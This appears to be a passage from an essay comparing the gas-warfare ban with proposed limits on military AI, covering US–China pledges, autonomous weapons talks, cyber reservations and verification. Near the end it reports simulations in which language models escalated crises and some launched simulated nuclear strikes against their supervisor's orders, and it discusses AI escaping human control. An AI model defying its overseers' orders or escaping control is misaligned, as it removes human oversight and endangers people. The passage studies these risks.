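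Fear of gas also strengthened the norm against it, partly because the danger was exaggerated. Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas warfare services in the United States and Britain campaigned after 1918 with frightening forecasts of future gas attacks, hoping to win protective tariffs and keep their budgets. Opponents of gas used the same forecasts to argue against it, and the campaign backfired, putting a ban back on the diplomatic agenda. Governments in the 1930s then planned for gas attacks far worse than were possible at the time, and the planners who later weighed the consequences of German retaliation had grown up with those forecasts.

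Chance played a part as well. The Hague delegates of 1899 accepted a ban on gas shells largely because no such shells existed and the promise seemed to require no sacrifice. The drafters of 1922 and 1925 could then present their bans as restating an old rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the drafters would have won agreement otherwise.

Deterrence and the norm could also work against each other. A credible threat needs gas near the enemy, trained crews and plans, all of which make first use easier. Britain's spray tanks and the American bombs at Bari were meant to support a threat of retaliation. The unreadiness that Brown traced to dislike of gas reduced the temptation to strike first, but it also weakened deterrence, as it did with Roosevelt's 1942 threat on behalf of China.

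After the war, each superpower credited the instrument it had relied on. In 1968 a Soviet delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks said that the Protocol had been a very important legal barrier in the Second World War, although he added that the Allied warnings had also influenced Germany. American officials, whose country had not ratified the Protocol, stressed Roosevelt's 1943 threat. Each side had an interest in defending its own policy, and the wartime documents support a mixture of the two explanations.

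### Why a few cases cannot settle it

A decision not to use gas shows only that the government expected the disadvantages to outweigh the gain, not how much fear of retaliation and the norm each contributed to those disadvantages. In the invented Normandy example, the government refrains whether the norm counts for 0 or 50 against using gas, so its restraint is not evidence for either value. We could learn much about the norm only from cases where the threat of retaliation was weak and the potential gain was large, but governments seldom recorded their reasoning in such cases because they seldom considered gas seriously.

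The possible causes also varied together across the cases. Ethiopia and China had no gas, few masks and little influence over the great powers, and their attackers looked down on them. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had gas and some protection, and were parties to the same treaty. Even the contrast within Japan's own conduct does not fully separate these causes.

Individual documents are better evidence of motive than the pattern of use and non-use. Henderson's protest of 1940 and the Japanese decision to overlook small Allied gas attacks show that principle and fear of retaliation were both motives, but not how common either was. No known document shows a leader refusing on principle to use gas when he expected a large gain and no retaliation of any kind.

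## AI rules that ban a use and leave the capability legal

Several governments now promise to limit how they use artificial intelligence while remaining free to build as much of it as they like. The Geneva Protocol worked in the same way, banning the use of gas in war but not its production. A government's *capability stockpile* is the models, tools and trained systems that it may lawfully keep but has promised not to use in a given way. The conditions that helped the gas ban hold between the major powers partly apply to a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but they apply poorly to a promise not to use AI to attack power grids.

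### What governments had promised by late 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to both governments, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their promise covers only that decision, so either government may let AI detect an incoming missile, rank targets and recommend a strike, provided that a person gives the order. It is a political statement that provides for no inspections and does not specify what happens if one side breaks it. The United States gave up little, because it had already adopted the same rule in its 2022 review of nuclear policy.

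Biden's successor, Donald Trump, met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that finds and destroys one truck without human approval would break the first version of the agreement but probably not the second.

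China's state news agency, Xinhua, did not mention a military agreement. In its report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi only urges both countries to always keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump also rejected worldwide regulation of AI on the day of the talks, so a treaty looks unlikely for now.

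The promise's wording is also ambiguous. In September the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers normally use that term for systems far smarter than any human, and in that sense the promise would probably cover no weapon now in service. Bessent plainly meant AI in general, but a government looking for an excuse could exploit the term, as belligerents exploited "sole object" in the Hague declaration of 1899.

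For more than a decade, diplomats at the UN in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, describes growing agreement on a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some types and uses of these weapons and restrict all others. Governments have not settled what belongs in either tier. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block agreement. In September 2026, Wan, Tefera and colleagues wrote in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Uppsala University) that the states doing so were also the ones most active in developing autonomous weapons.

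Britain has proposed something wider. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
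- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact would therefore regulate how developers look after their stockpiles of capabilities, which the Protocol never did for gas. But the compact names no forbidden use, military or civilian.

| Commitment | What it forbids | What states may keep | What happens if a rival breaks it |
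|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | Leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine | All nuclear weapons, and AI for warning, planning and advice | Not stated |
| US–China talks, 2026, as Bessent described them | Major military action without human involvement, or possibly any military decision without it | Every military AI system | Not stated |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Everything the existing laws of war allow | Nothing agreed |
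| Manchester Compact, proposed | No particular use | Everything, subject to disclosure and outside checks | Not stated |

None of these commitments has a retaliation clause, and they hardly need one. A government can withdraw a purely political promise with an announcement, as any American president could have done with Roosevelt's 1943 pledge. The French reservation mattered because France had accepted a legal duty and wanted a way out of it.

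### "No gas" and "no AI"

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judge a limit on a weapon by how the weapon's horror compares with its usefulness and by whether states could keep the limit. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, states' own forces can comply, each side can check on the other, and few countries have to take part. Military value counts most. The great powers banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible.

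In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre argue that a rule of "No AI" would lack the clarity of a complete ban on gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Those states did regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines and exploding bullets, and Lamberth and Scharre think governments could likewise limit particular military uses of AI.

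What counted as gas was not quite as clear as this comparison suggests, since governments argued for decades over tear gas and white phosphorus. But those were borderline cases, and nobody doubted that mustard gas was gas. AI is harder to define, since the term might cover a missile's guidance software, a translation program and a system that picks targets.

In 2025 the legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, drew a more pessimistic lesson. She points out that the law on gas became far-reaching only in 1993, with a ban on possession and a system of inspections. She names four obstacles to a similar rule for AI: no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, civilian algorithms that armies can adapt, rivalry between the major powers, and software that leaves few physical traces. She also warns that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central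 to military power. Gas never became central, but AI may already be, at least for drones and targeting.

Wan and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a duty to report. The number with independent verification rose to 17 in the 1990s, then fell to none in the following decade. The Uppsala researchers call treaties without enforcement fragile, but their figures describe what the treaties provide for, not whether states obeyed them. The Protocol had no inspectors, yet the great powers kept it with one another throughout the Second World War, so a lack of oversight does not by itself show whether an AI rule would hold.

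### The wartime conditions applied to AI

Restraint in using gas depended on at least five conditions. Governments could see a gas attack and usually tell who was responsible, and the victim or an ally could respond with gas. The line between using gas and not using it was simple, leaders controlled the stocks, and no first attack was likely to win the war outright. The table applies these conditions to three uses of AI that governments might ban.

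| Condition | Nuclear launch delegated to AI | Autonomous weapons without human control | AI-run cyberattacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use is visible and attributable | The launch is, the delegation is not | The attack is, the lack of human control is not | The damage is, but the attacker may not be |
| A reply in kind is possible | Possible but self-defeating | Between strong powers | Between states, hardly against criminals |
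| The line is simple | Fairly | Not yet | No |
| Leaders control release | Yes, if they keep the promise | Partly | Poorly |
| The first blow does not decide the war | Depends on surviving forces | Usually | Probably |

Doctors could often identify gas injuries, although governments still argued over particular attacks. A missile looks the same whether a program or a general launched it. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a rival probably could not observe whether a state was keeping limits on AI in nuclear command. They also note that a "smart" weapon may look like a "dumb" one, and that a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left. Nuclear inspectors could take physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from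 a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable, generally accepted test exists for AI.

Even when a human takes part, it may be unclear who really decided. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues, relying on an investigation by the newspaper Military Times, say the likely cause was old data in Maven, an AI targeting system that still listed the school as a military compound. The people involved deferred to the system. If that account is right, the strike satisfied the promise Bessent described, because humans were involved.

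Cyberattacks are even harder to attribute. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in 2026, Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished their work. A government deciding whether to retaliate could be unsure who attacked it and whether the attacker had used AI.

If Germany had gassed London, Britain could have hurt Germany by using gas in return. But if a state responded to a rival's delegation of nuclear launch decisions to a machine by doing the same, it would increase the risk of accidental war for both countries. Fear of nuclear retaliation can deter a launch, but it does little to deter delegation. The better reason to keep the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear launches is that leaders have little wish to give up the decision, which would be true even if the other side cheated.

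With autonomous weapons, the powers with the most advanced forces could retaliate against one another, while a poorer country might be unable to, like Ethiopia in 1935. However, AI may spread faster than gas did. Lamberth and Scharre note that open versions of two well-known AI models appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and that running a copied model takes much less computing power than training it. A weak state could therefore acquire the means to retaliate fairly quickly, as could an armed group with no cities to retaliate against.

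States with cyber forces can retaliate in kind, but they would be trying to restrict a practice that has already begun. Bessent complained in the same interview of Chinese AI models "being used in cyberattacks". In the First World War, the ability to retaliate did not make either side give up gas once both were using it. A ban on AI-run attacks would have a better chance if it covered something states had not yet done to one another, such as shutting off a country's power or water.

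The rule "a human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons" is nearly as simple as "no gas". It is harder to interpret if an officer has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation, but both sides would recognise a fully automatic launch as a breach.

The equivalent rule for autonomous weapons needs more work. Bruun reports that India wants an agreed definition before any treaty, while Pakistan and Palestine say none is necessary, partly because autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons. She finds that past bans have been based on a weapon's physical description, function, effect or use, so a treaty need not define a whole class of weapons. For autonomous weapons, she suggests forbidding functions that take away a user's control over targeting. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is somewhat encouraging because it forbids lasers designed to blind without limiting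 laser power, and states have kept to it, though armies had little interest in such lasers.

Lamberth and Scharre offer a cruder rule whose violation a rival could see, such as a ban on all small armed drones, with or without AI. This ban would be almost as clear as "no gas", but it would require armies to give up one of their most useful weapons.

A rule against AI-run attacks on infrastructure has several unclear boundaries. Attackers often let AI do part of the work and do the rest themselves. A spy who breaks into a power company's network may need the same access as a saboteur. The electricity that runs a hospital may also run a military base. Lamberth and Scharre find that rules confining a weapon to military targets have fared badly in wartime, and a ban on attacking infrastructure would be a similar rule.

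Limits on weapons that can go astray are harder to keep. The powers that held gas could lock their shells in depots, and Japan took chemical shells away from its front-line units in 1944 partly to prevent unauthorised use. Restraint over bombing cities was more fragile. Britain and Germany began the war avoiding attacks on cities, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler answered with the Blitz.

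A leader who delegates launch decisions to an AI gives up control of them, so a ban on delegation protects that control. Fujimoto and Benz report experiments that suggest why this matters. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. No lives were at stake in the simulations, and newer systems have replaced these models, so the results do not predict what a military system would do, but they are still a good reason not to give one the authority to launch.

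Control is weakest in cyberspace because attack software is much easier to steal than a mustard gas factory. A thief can copy the software in minutes. Malicious code can also spread beyond its target without any AI, as the NotPetya program did in 2017. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world and stopped work at ports far from the war.

A threat of retaliation deters only if the victim can still carry it out. Nuclear powers spent decades building forces that could survive a first strike, and fear of losing their leaders in such a strike has tempted some towards automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although it kept officers in the chain. A ban on delegating launch decisions to machines will be easiest to keep where both sides are confident that their commanders would survive.

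An attack by autonomous weapons is unlikely to end a war between large states in a day. A cyberattack probably would not either, since engineers can restore a power grid. An attack that also disabled the victim's cyber forces would be more tempting, because it would reduce p, the chance of a reply in the restraint condition, and therefore the expected loss from retaliation.

### A French-style reservation for cyberattacks

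Suppose that governments nevertheless agreed not to let AI systems attack the power, water, health or communications networks of another party without human direction. A government that copied the French statement of 1926 would add something like this:

1. The agreement binds this government only towards states that have ratified it or acceded to it.
2. The agreement shall cease to bind this government towards any enemy state whose armed forces, or whose allies, do not respect its prohibitions.

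The French, British and Soviet declarations released each country from the Protocol only toward an enemy whose forces or allies had broken it. Lamberth and Scharre describe them as ending the agreement if any one country failed to comply, which is much too broad.

Suppose A and B are at war, C is B's ally, D is A's ally, and all four have joined with this reservation. If an AI system then shuts down A's power grid, what A may do depends on who was behind it.

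- **B's armed forces did it.** A's duty towards B ends at once, without notice or any finding by a neutral body. A may let its own AI attack B's hospitals and water supply as well as its power grid, and nothing in the text restores the duty when B stops.
- **C's armed forces did it.** A is free to attack B too, even if B knew nothing about it. Japanese use of gas could have freed Britain towards Germany in the same way from September 1940.
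- **A criminal gang did it, with attack software stolen from B.** The gang is neither B's army nor its ally, so A still owes its duty to B.

In the last case, A's investigators find B's code in the wreckage, conclude that B was responsible and retaliate. This makes A the first to break the agreement. B's reservation then frees it from its obligations to A, and also to D, which has attacked nobody. Each government believes the other broke the agreement first, and both can cite the same clause.

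Some invented numbers show how stolen tools make this mistake more likely. Before examining the code, A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B was responsible and a 40 per cent chance that it was somebody else. B's attacks carry B's code 80 per cent of the time, and other people's attacks carry it 30 per cent of the time. The chance that B is guilty, once A has found the code, is

0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

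If B's software then leaks, so that other attackers use it 60 per cent of the time, a government that retaliates whenever it finds B's code would be wrong about one time in three, up from one in five before the leak. With gas there were usually few suspects, because almost nobody except the opposing army had gas shells and guns within range.

False attribution also weakens the threat of retaliation. B benefits from restraint only if A doesn't retaliate against it for attacks it didn't make. Suppose B expects to gain 60 from an attack, and A would retaliate with a probability of 0.8, causing B to lose 100. The expected loss is 80, so B refrains. If B also faces a 0.3 chance of retaliation for somebody else's attack, restraint reduces its expected loss by only 50. That is less than the 60 it would gain, so B has a reason to attack unless the norm makes up the difference.

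An AI rule with a reservation like Israel's wider one to the Protocol, which covers irregular groups operating from an enemy's territory, would make the problem of hacking gangs worse, because hackers routinely work through computers in uninvolved countries.

A more careful clause would borrow from the old law of reprisals. It would require A to publish its evidence and give B time to answer, perhaps three days. It would also limit the reply to similar targets, restore the duty when the attacks stopped and leave out the allies. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could carry A's accusation and B's answer.

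The delay would be a military disadvantage, as it was for the British air force in 1940, whose spray tanks took 12 hours to fit. Access to an enemy's network can disappear as soon as someone fixes the flaw that allowed it. A government that planned to wait would want to have access in advance, and an enemy that discovered this access could easily mistake it for preparation for a first strike.

### Use bans as a first step

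Supporters of use bans can point out that bans on possessing biological and chemical weapons followed the Protocol. Lamberth and Scharre think arms control often builds on earlier success, as ancient rules against poison helped produce the modern treaties. They also argue that it can be easier to forbid a weapon before armies rely on it, which is a reason to accept an incomplete rule now. They suggest starting with fairly uncontroversial steps, such as an agreement on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels.

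Wan and colleagues recommend acting without waiting for the major powers, following the method of the Oslo Process, talks on cluster munitions that began in 2007 outside the UN framework. Governments there agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 members. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since, but Wan and colleagues maintain that using them now damages the user's reputation.

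Oslo is better evidence for acting without the great powers than for banning only use, because the Convention on Cluster Munitions also forbids making and keeping the weapons. The Protocol is a better example of banning only use, but states took 68 years to get from it to a complete ban on chemical weapons, and Ethiopian, Chinese and Iranian soldiers died of gas in the meantime. Bruun adds that governments' views of a weapon's military usefulness have shaped past agreements more than almost anything else, and that the UN convention's outright bans mostly cover weapons in which states had shown no interest.

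A ban on a use of AI might also do less to hold back preparation than the gas ban did. Brown thought the gas treaties had worked partly by discouraging armies from buying gas and training with it. But private companies build the most capable AI models for civilian customers and will keep doing so whatever armies promise, so AI capabilities would grow even if every army lost interest.

A promise can still help officials who want to resist a proposal. Admiral Leahy could answer Marshall in 1945 by citing Roosevelt's pledge, and an American or Chinese officer could cite the 2024 statement to oppose a plan to automate nuclear launches. Governments give up very little to get this benefit, and it does not depend on verification.

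### Where a use ban would be empty

A ban on use gives little protection if a government can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one before anybody notices. In the 1930s a state that wanted to wage gas war needed factories, filled shells and trained crews, and its neighbours had a fair chance of seeing some of them. Lamberth and Scharre note that updating software is far quicker than building a missile. An army could take just an afternoon, perhaps on the first day of a war, to remove the step where a human approves each target. Rivals would know this and would have to assume the worst, so the ban would have little effect on their own plans.

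Banning possession would not automatically work better than banning use. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which relies on its members' word. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons while a member of the biological convention, and defectors, not the treaty's procedures, exposed the programme. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with that convention because it feared for companies' secrets, much as Wilson had suspected European motives for inspecting German chemical plants in 1919.

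The 1925 objection that nobody could separate industrial chemicals from war chemicals also applies to AI. However, training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to detect than chlorine. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) considers a US–China agreement under which each side would declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. The agreement would give each side warning, which the Protocol did not, without banning the use or possession of AI. Daley insists that the warning must come during training, because a regime that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

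He also describes how such monitoring could undermine itself. Inspectors who learn enough to rule out cheating may also learn how fast a rival can expand its computing power and where its weak points are. The rival therefore shares less, doubts about compliance grow, and critics at home demand still more access. A state ahead in AI would also reject monitoring if it expected its lead to become permanent and decisive.

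The threat of retaliation does even less to prevent accidents and loss of control. Nobody chose to release the mustard gas at Bari, and no threat could have prevented it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a development ban on this ground. They expect that superintelligent systems built with current methods would not reliably share human aims, that such a system might disable humanity, and that humanity would get no second attempt. A rule against misuse would not help, because the system's owners would no longer control it.

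One proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Outside monitored sites, the agreement would prohibit anyone from holding more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could undermine the limits. The paper acknowledges this weakness and the lack of political will. In 1922 the gas experts at Washington declared a ban on research impossible to supervise. AI research would be at least as hard to police as chemistry, since much of it needs only a computer.

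The strength of this case depends on how likely loss of control is. People who think it unlikely will object that the agreement gives up far too much, including useful technology and the American lead. No promise about how AI will be used will reassure those who, like Scher and colleagues, take a one-in-ten chance of human extinction seriously.

Threats could still influence the decision to build such a system. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate AI alone. The threat would target the government that builds the system, because a machine that has escaped control has no cities to threaten. States would also be punishing a country for possessing a capability it had not yet used, which no reservation to the Geneva Protocol allowed.
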